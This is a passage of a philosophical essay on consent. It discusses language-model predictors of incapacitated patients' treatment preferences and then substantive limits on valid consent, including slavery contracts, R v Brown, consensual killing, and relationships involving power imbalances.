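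In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 artificial patients modelled on the choices of real people with a history of cancer. The patients chose between two treatments that differed in factors such as expected survival, side effects and cost. Given five earlier answers, GPT-4 predicted the choice correctly 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Given ten, it was right 64% of the time, and further answers helped less and less.

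The highest figure is from a workshop study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 people in Singapore trained a language model to represent their wishes about resuscitation. In each round, participants told the system their preferences before considering a scenario. The result therefore shows how well a model can apply wishes that someone has just described, which is easier than working out the wishes of someone who never described them. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a project to extend the prototype into a "co-pilot" that would also show patients where their priorities conflict and help them decide for themselves.

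These experiments used language models that are already old, so they don't show how accurate predictors could become. Language models also don't automatically learn a person's values from a few examples. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of choices about who should receive a donor organ, language models predicted a person's choices little or no better after seeing 20 of that person's earlier ones. The examples did contain useful information, since a simple neural network that the researchers fitted to the same 20 was right 82% of the time.

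### When the patient cannot decide

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), who proposed the personalised version, give its fullest defence in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They say we should compare it with what happens now. Relatives are often wrong, find the decision very stressful, and may be acting on their own wishes. Some patients have no relatives, and decades of campaigns have persuaded few people to write advance directives. A predictor could help even if it was no more accurate than a relative. Earp and colleagues want families and doctors to treat its prediction as one more piece of evidence and to remain responsible for the decision.

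Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that there is a dilemma for this kind of model. If the patient's messages show what she would want, such as one telling a friend that she would hate to live on a ventilator, her family should read them directly, because a model doesn't preserve when she wrote them, to whom, or whether she was joking. If nothing in her messages bears on the decision, the model will fall back on patterns in other people's writing but still answer in her style, so her family may believe they are hearing her views. Marchegiani would prefer software that searches a patient's records for relevant remarks and shows them word for word, with their dates and context.

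That would be a useful tool, and it answers the worry about false confidence well. But the dilemma is too simple, because evidence of what someone would want can be spread across many small choices, none of which states it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 predicted patients' answers to 20 questions from 28 other answers they had given. Those 28 answers showed how the patients weighed survival against cost and health, but a relative who read them all might not have seen the pattern.

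Funer and Hempeler object that a prediction is the wrong kind of thing to replace a decision. They quote Buchanan and Brock, who wrote that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". When a woman signs a directive, her act changes how doctors ought to treat her later. If a model predicts what she would have signed, doctors learn something about her, but she hasn't acted. Funer and Hempeler therefore rank an explicit directive above even a very accurate prediction, and want more effort to go into helping people write directives.

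Earp and colleagues agree about the ranking, and they report one suggestion that would close part of the gap between prediction and consent. A model could draft a directive while the patient can still read, correct and sign it. Her signature would make the prediction her decision. She could also say in advance whether doctors should use the software if she loses capacity, or ignore it and listen to her sister.

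Without such an instruction, a predictor can serve only one of Enoch's two values. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, makes this point about its own results. Software seems futile to a doctor who thinks of autonomy as sovereignty, since it doesn't help the patient decide, but it may be valuable to one who thinks autonomy means getting treatment that fits one's own preferences. The survey adds that relatives who guess at a patient's wishes can't restore her sovereignty either, so sovereignty is no reason to prefer them to software.

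Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, concludes that we shouldn't defend predictors as a way of respecting autonomy, because respecting someone's autonomy takes more than giving her the right treatment. Annoni thinks predictors could still be worth having because they honour a patient's unique identity or lighten the burden on her family. The disagreement with Earp and colleagues is partly about the word "autonomy". A predictor that helps a woman's last months fit what she cared about benefits her, whether or not we call that respecting her autonomy.

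Even a correct prediction doesn't settle what to do. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two parts of the usual rule for relatives, the question of what the patient would have chosen and the moral claim that others should choose the same. Software can help only with the first. One reason to doubt the moral claim is that people change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways. A model that has learned from a woman's emails at sixty may describe preferences she no longer has at eighty.

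Relatives also seem to distinguish predicting a patient's choice from making the decision. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that relatives should decide how to use it. The other five wouldn't use one because they had chosen what they thought was best for the patient and hadn't tried to guess the patient's wishes. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the worry that families and doctors might feel obliged, or even be legally obliged, to follow a very accurate predictor.

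Some interviewees feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the software would be biased against minorities. The fear of bias has some basis. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have an order against resuscitation, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on these records could wrongly predict that patients who distrust doctors want every possible treatment.

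### Overruling a patient who can decide

Defenders of these predictors don't propose using them on people who can decide for themselves. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that competent patients may one day refuse treatments that highly reliable algorithms predict they would be glad to have had. The eight patients who refused in the opening example are in this position.

Existing studies can't show that software knows better than a patient who can say what she wants. They count a prediction as correct when it matches what the person said she wanted, so her own answer is correct by definition. To show, for example, that the software is right 95% of the time and she is right only 90% of the time, researchers would need some other measure of what is good for her. They might ask patients afterwards whether they were glad of the treatment. But treatment can change what people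 value, as psychedelics may, and people often come to accept things that others should never have done to them.

Earp and colleagues do accept one idea that could bring a predictor's recommendation into conflict with a competent patient's choice. When the philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether the software should predict the choice a person would actually make or the one that best fits her deeper values, they preferred the deeper values. They say, for instance, that doctors shouldn't withhold drugs from an unconscious patient just because a morbid fear of needles would have made him refuse the drip. This is sensible while he is unconscious, and it agrees with what Enoch says about the same kind of patient. But once he wakes up and refuses, software of this kind would still recommend the drip.

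Schwan's *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters* explains why the two values seldom conflict in ordinary medicine. People who are able to make a decision usually make one that fits their commitments, so a doctor who respects a competent patient's choice normally serves both values. An accurate predictor of deeper values would identify the exceptions. It might give doctors good evidence that a particular woman is refusing something she would want if she were less frightened or less stubborn. A doctor who hid that evidence from her would be letting her down, but having it doesn't transfer the decision to the doctor, just as being good at guessing which novels Ruth would enjoy lending doesn't give Omar the right to take them.

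Enoch isn't certain that doctors must always respect a refusal. He thinks it may be permissible to give a life-saving transfusion to a conscious patient who refuses only because he is afraid of needles. If that is right, other values can outweigh sovereignty when enough is at stake and the refusal is shallow enough. But the doctors would still have to justify overruling him. They couldn't claim he had consented, however sure they were of what he would say the next day.

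## Why is valid consent sometimes not enough?

Some acts seem wrong even when the person affected has agreed to them. Armin Meiwes, whose trial began in Germany in 2003, killed and ate a man who had agreed to it. Many people's first thought is that the victim must have been out of his mind. Most people would say that Meiwes shouldn't have done it even if the victim was competent, knew exactly what would happen, and had not been deceived or threatened.

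They could explain this in three ways. They could say that the consent was invalid after all, or that some rights can't be waived, so no consent could have released Meiwes. Or they could accept that the consent was valid and say that the act was wrong for some other reason.

In *When Consent Doesn't Work*, Hyams (2011) calls limits of this kind "substantive" because they depend on what a person agrees to. Threats, lies and incompetence set "procedural" limits, which depend on the circumstances in which she agrees.

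### Selling oneself into slavery

The classic example of a substantive limit comes from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill opposed stopping adults from making choices that harm only themselves, but he thought the law was right not to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery.

Mill gave two reasons for not letting a man sell himself into slavery. The first is that we normally leave people alone partly because a man's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is "desirable, or at the least endurable, to him". Once he is a slave, his staying is no longer evidence of this, because he can't leave. This reason treats choice as a proxy for a person's good. The second is that freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free", because he would be giving up all future use of the liberty that justified letting him decide.

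Neither reason depends on the man being confused. A woman might sell herself into slavery to pay for her brother's heart operation and fully understand the terms. But Mill's second reason seems to rule out too much. A dying patient who asks for a lethal injection also gives up all future use of her freedom, and many people think she may do so.

Slavery contracts seem special because they let someone else hold the slave to the agreement. If a woman only wanted to obey a man's orders, she could choose to do so each day for the rest of her life without a contract. He would need the contract only if she later refused. If it let her leave every month, she would have a very bad job but would not be a slave. So the right she can't give up may be the right to change her mind.

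Mill thought his reasons applied well beyond slavery. He doubted that any agreement, except one about money, should leave people with no freedom to withdraw. The German writer Wilhelm von Humboldt had argued that either spouse should be able to end a marriage just by saying so. Mill found this too simple, because a husband or wife may have planned a whole life around the marriage, and there may be children. He thought these facts should have little effect on a spouse's legal freedom to leave, but that they mattered a great deal to whether leaving was right.

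### Killing someone for a trivial reason

The right to change one's mind doesn't explain why it is wrong to kill a man who consents and never changes his mind. Suppose a healthy man lets an acquaintance shoot him dead because the acquaintance is curious what it feels like to kill someone. Most people think this is very wrong, although many of them would allow a doctor to end the life of a dying patient who is in pain and asks to die.

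In real life, we would suspect, probably rightly, that the healthy man was severely depressed. But if we call him incompetent only because of what he chose, we can't then use his incompetence to explain what is wrong with the shooting, because our view of the shooting is what led us to call him incompetent.

If nobody can waive the right to life, the shooting violates the man's right, but so does the lethal injection. The right to decide about one's own things doesn't normally depend on having good reasons, so Ruth may lend or refuse to lend a novel on a whim. This counts against the reply that people can waive the right to life only for a good reason.

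The remaining explanation handles both cases more easily. The healthy man releases his acquaintance from a duty not to kill him, but strong reasons against the shooting remain. He would have had many more good years, his family will grieve, and curiosity is a poor reason to end a life. In the patient's case, relieving her pain may be a good enough reason to end her life.

This seems to imply that the acquaintance doesn't wrong the man he shoots, which some people will find hard to accept. Renzo offers a way to avoid this implication. He says consent lifts only "consent-sensitive" duties, and an act can still wrong a consenting person in other ways, such as by being disrespectful. The acquaintance may wrong the man by treating his life as entertainment, even though he doesn't kill him against his will. If so, people can give up the right not to be killed but not every claim to respect.

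### Injury for pleasure

The leading English case on consent to injury is *Regina -v- Brown (Anthony)* (1993), usually called *R v Brown*. A group of men met in private for sadomasochistic sex, in which some beat, cut or branded others who had agreed to it. They had code words for stopping. Nobody suffered permanent injury or complained to the police, who found out while investigating something else. The trial judge ruled that consent was no defence, so the men pleaded guilty to assault and, in some cases, wounding. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, dismissed their appeals by three to two, according to the law report in The Independent.

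Lord Templeman, in the majority, gave two explanations. He called some of the younger participants' consents "dubious or worthless", citing their age and the use of drink and drugs, and he said that society must protect itself against "a cult of violence". The doubts about consent could have justified convicting men whose partners had not validly agreed, but they can't justify the general rule, which applies equally to a sober couple in their forties.

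*Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs* (Rees and Ichikawa, 2024) discusses a 1967 case in which an American court convicted a man of aggravated assault for what was probably a consensual sadomasochistic scene. The court reasoned that a normal person in full possession of his faculties does not freely consent to force likely to injure him badly. On this reasoning, agreeing to such force is itself proof that a person is not competent to consent.

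English law also lets people waive the right against injury in some cases, such as boxing, tattooing and surgery. Lord Jauncey, also in the majority, held that consent is a defence if no real injury results, but that if the injury is more than "transient and trifling", consent is a defence only in recognised exceptions such as sport. The judges relied on an earlier ruling that people should not injure each other "for no good reason".

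Criminal law suggests that consent can be valid and still be outweighed. In an 1882 case about a bare-knuckle fight, Mr Justice Hawkins said that a man who agrees to fight may lose his own right to sue, but can't stop the Crown from prosecuting to protect the public. The old law against maiming is an even clearer example. It was a crime to disable a willing man because the king might need him as a soldier, a reason unrelated to any wrong done to the man himself.

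The majority may still have been mistaken about the public interest. Lord Lowry objected that sadomasochism did not contribute to family life or the welfare of society, but many tattoos don't either. His worries about infection and about things getting out of hand are better reasons, although boxing can get out of hand too. Lord Mustill, who dissented, thought the case should have been about private sexual relations, "if about anything at all", and not about violence.

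Parliament has since written the rule into the *Domestic Abuse Act 2021*, which says that consent to serious harm for sexual gratification is no defence. The rule does not apply when the harm is a sexually transmitted infection and the person who caught it knew or believed that their partner had it. Another part of the Act makes consent a defence to strangulation, unless the strangulation causes serious harm that the accused intended or recklessly risked. The official notes to the *Justice (Sexual Offences and Trafficking Victims) Act (Northern Ireland) 2022* describe Northern Ireland's similar rule as balancing individual rights against the public interest.

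A better argument for such laws is that they protect people who never consented. A man who has badly injured his partner may claim that she wanted it, and she may be dead or too frightened to contradict him. A strict rule prevents him from using this defence, but it also means that some people whose partners did agree will be convicted. Someone can support the rule for this reason without thinking that those partners' consent was invalid.

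### Hyams's two principles

Hyams looks for the moral principles behind limits on consent. He says most writers who go beyond intuition appeal to paternalism, the view that some of our decisions have no moral force, for our own good. This could explain why nobody can consent to torture, which is almost never good for the victim, and why a small girl can buy a chocolate mouse but can't consent to surgery by herself.

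But paternalism doesn't explain why threats invalidate consent. A man who hands over his bicycle at gunpoint may be making an excellent decision. Hyams therefore adds two principles about what should happen after someone violates another person's rights or threatens to:

- The no-gain principle: the person who did it should not gain from it.
- The no-loss principle: the victim should not suffer losses from it.

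We need the first principle to explain why a thief who catches fish from a stolen boat should give up the fish as well as the boat, even if the owner wasn't using the boat and has lost nothing. The second explains why the victims of a suicide bomber deserve compensation from somebody, even though the bomber can't pay.

Hyams applies these principles to consent by treating rights as things people can gain and lose. If the cyclist's consent were valid, he would lose his right to the bicycle and the gunman would gain one. To prevent that gain and loss, we treat the consent as invalid. Hyams suggests this applies only when the violation or threat leaves the person no reasonable alternative to consenting. For example, it is reasonable to give up £40 to stop someone stealing £50, but not £100.

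The principles explain the gunman's case well, but they have trouble with a patient who has no reasonable alternative to surgery because somebody shot her. Hyams says the principles apply as long as the person consenting is the victim of the violation, even if the person receiving consent did nothing wrong. That seems to make her consent to the surgeon invalid, which is absurd. He could reply that the no-loss principle is meant to reduce her losses, and that letting her consent to surgery does this. But then the principle can't invalidate every consent that results from a violation.

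Hyams's principles also don't explain the cases in this section. Nobody violated or threatened the rights of the woman who sold herself for her brother's sake, or of the willing participants in *R v Brown*. Hyams leaves such cases to paternalism, which only partly fits them. The woman knew that slavery would be bad for her and accepted it for her brother. And if competent adults have a claim against paternalism, as Bromwich and Millum think, overruling their decision isn't justified just because it is bad for them.

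Refusing to take part in a consensual act is easier to justify than forbidding it. An acquaintance who won't shoot a man who consents to being shot doesn't override any of the man's rights, because nobody has a right to another person's help in getting killed. A law against the shooting, however, stops two people from doing what both have agreed to.

### Students, teenagers and people with power over them

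Rees and Ichikawa discuss two relationships that are wrong even though the person with less power wanted them at the time. In one, Taylor, a 20-year-old student, admires her professor, Gregory, a married man in his mid-forties. He notices and encourages her admiration, adding personal messages and then innuendo to his comments on her work, and they have a secret affair. In the other, Lily, who is 15, has a sexual relationship with Kyle, who is 22, and is proud that an adult is interested in her. Neither Taylor nor Lily feels pressured, but Rees and Ichikawa have no doubt that both men seriously wrong them.

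People often explain the wrong by saying that neither Taylor nor Lily could have consented. Rees and Ichikawa argue that this gives survivors an unfair choice. To recognise years later that Gregory wronged her, Taylor has to conclude that she was incapable of making the decision. If she is sure she did make it, she has to conclude that he did nothing wrong. Rees and Ichikawa call the first conclusion "agential demotion", which means treating someone who can consent as though she couldn't. They think it can lead her to distrust her own desires and leave other decisions to other people.

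Rees and Ichikawa respond by giving up the assumption that a serious sexual wrong must be non-consensual. Teachers have duties of care to their students, as adults do to children, and a student's or child's agreement doesn't cancel them. Rees and Ichikawa add, more tentatively, that intimacy creates further duties, and that it can be wrong to draw someone into a relationship that you have good reason to think she will rightly regret. They cite a survey in which women who had sexual contact with their teachers as psychology graduate students judged it more harshly later than they had at the time.

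To some extent, the law already separates whether a person consented from whether the act is allowed. Canada's Criminal Code treats the consent of people under 16 as no defence for the accused, rather than declaring them unable to consent. People who want universities to ban affairs between professors and students seldom want the professors prosecuted for rape, as they presumably would if they thought the students hadn't consented.

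The most serious objection is that competence may depend on the decision. On Buchanan and Brock's sliding scale, Lily might be competent to refuse Kyle, or to have a boyfriend her own age, but not to agree to a relationship that is likely to harm her. Rees and Ichikawa reply that her inability to consent was supposed to explain why the relationship is wrong, but on this view the badness of the relationship explains why she can't consent. They also say that the view wrongly treats Kyle as though he had ignored a refusal.

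Their reply works well against a standard that rises only with the risk of harm, but the decision may also be harder to make. To judge a relationship with an adult, a 15-year-old has to understand motives and differences in power that she has little experience of and the adult knows much more about. On Dougherty's view, she might be in too poor a position for her yes to release him from his duty, even if she reasons as well as anyone her age. This wouldn't imply that she is incapable in general, or that what Kyle did is as bad as ignoring a refusal.

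Rees and Ichikawa also argue that people usually know better than outsiders whether they have consented. (They don't say the same about mistreatment. Someone who thinks she has been mistreated is usually right, but someone who thinks she hasn't may realise only later that she was.) A person usually knows whether she agreed to something. But Rees and Ichikawa use "consent" to mean valid consent, and Miguel, who joined the vaccine trial believing it must be safe, knew only that he had agreed, not whether his consent was valid.

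The harm of agential demotion also can't show that someone was able to consent, because by their own definition it happens only to people who could. Their account is therefore convincing for Taylor, who is an adult, but much less so for Lily. On either view, Kyle seriously wrongs Lily, and lawmakers have good reason to forbid such relationships however mature a particular teenager is.

### Is consent enough for sex between equals?

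In *Consent Is Not Enough*, McPherson objects to what he calls the liberal view of sex, on which there is nothing wrong with casual sex if everyone involved consents. He thinks this view can't explain why rape is one of the worst things one person can do to another. Flicking someone's ear without permission also violates their consent, and if sex has no special significance, it is hard to see why rape is so much worse. McPherson says we need something like the idea of the sacred to explain this. He concludes that sex belongs in a lifelong marriage, and that colleges which teach students only about consent encourage them to treat one another as replaceable.

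The philosopher Alan Goldman says that rape is an extreme violation of a person's body and of her right not to be humiliated. McPherson replies that rape is humiliating partly because it is sexual. In McPherson's view, this is not just because most people happen to care a great deal about sex, since rape would be no less grave if the victim cared less than most people or recovered fully through therapy.

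A liberal can use Dougherty's case of the comatose patient to reply that how serious it is to violate a right depends on how much people in general need control over the matter, not on how one victim reacts.

Even if sex has special significance, McPherson's conclusion about marriage doesn't follow. People's homes matter a great deal to them, which helps explain why burglary is worse than taking an umbrella, but that doesn't make it wrong to lend a stranger your home for the weekend.

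McPherson is right that consent isn't enough, but liberals can agree. Goldman holds that the same moral rules apply to sex as to everything else, and Peter Singer mentions honesty and concern for others. We can condemn Gregory by those rules without condemning all casual sex. Woodard, in *Bad Sex and Consent*, argues that sex can harm or wrong people who have validly consented, for instance when they agree because of psychological pressure or social expectations.

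### Do these limits show that consent is only a proxy?

A man's willingness to be shot clearly doesn't settle whether shooting him is permissible, but consent could still matter in itself. How strong a consideration is and whether anything deeper explains it are separate questions. Someone can think that pain is bad in itself and still go to the dentist. Consent could likewise have fundamental weight but be outweighed by the value of a life, or the act could breach a duty that consent can't remove.

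A better test is whether consent makes any difference once we know that an act is bad for the person who agreed to it. Suppose someone painlessly shoots two healthy men in their sleep, each with many good years ahead. One had calmly asked for this and never changed his mind, while the other knew nothing about it. If consent were only evidence of what is good for people, it would be irrelevant here, because we already know that both men would have been better off alive. Yet the second man was killed without his permission, which seems to give him a complaint that the first lacks, even if both killings are wrong.

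A defender of the proxy view can say that people have more to fear from a killer who doesn't ask first. But as with the anaesthetised patient, that doesn't explain the second man's own complaint.

The limit on slavery somewhat supports the view that consent has derivative weight. If people have the power to consent because control over their lives is valuable, it makes sense that they can't use it to put themselves permanently under someone else's control. Someone who thinks consent is fundamental can accept the same limit, but needs a separate reason for it.
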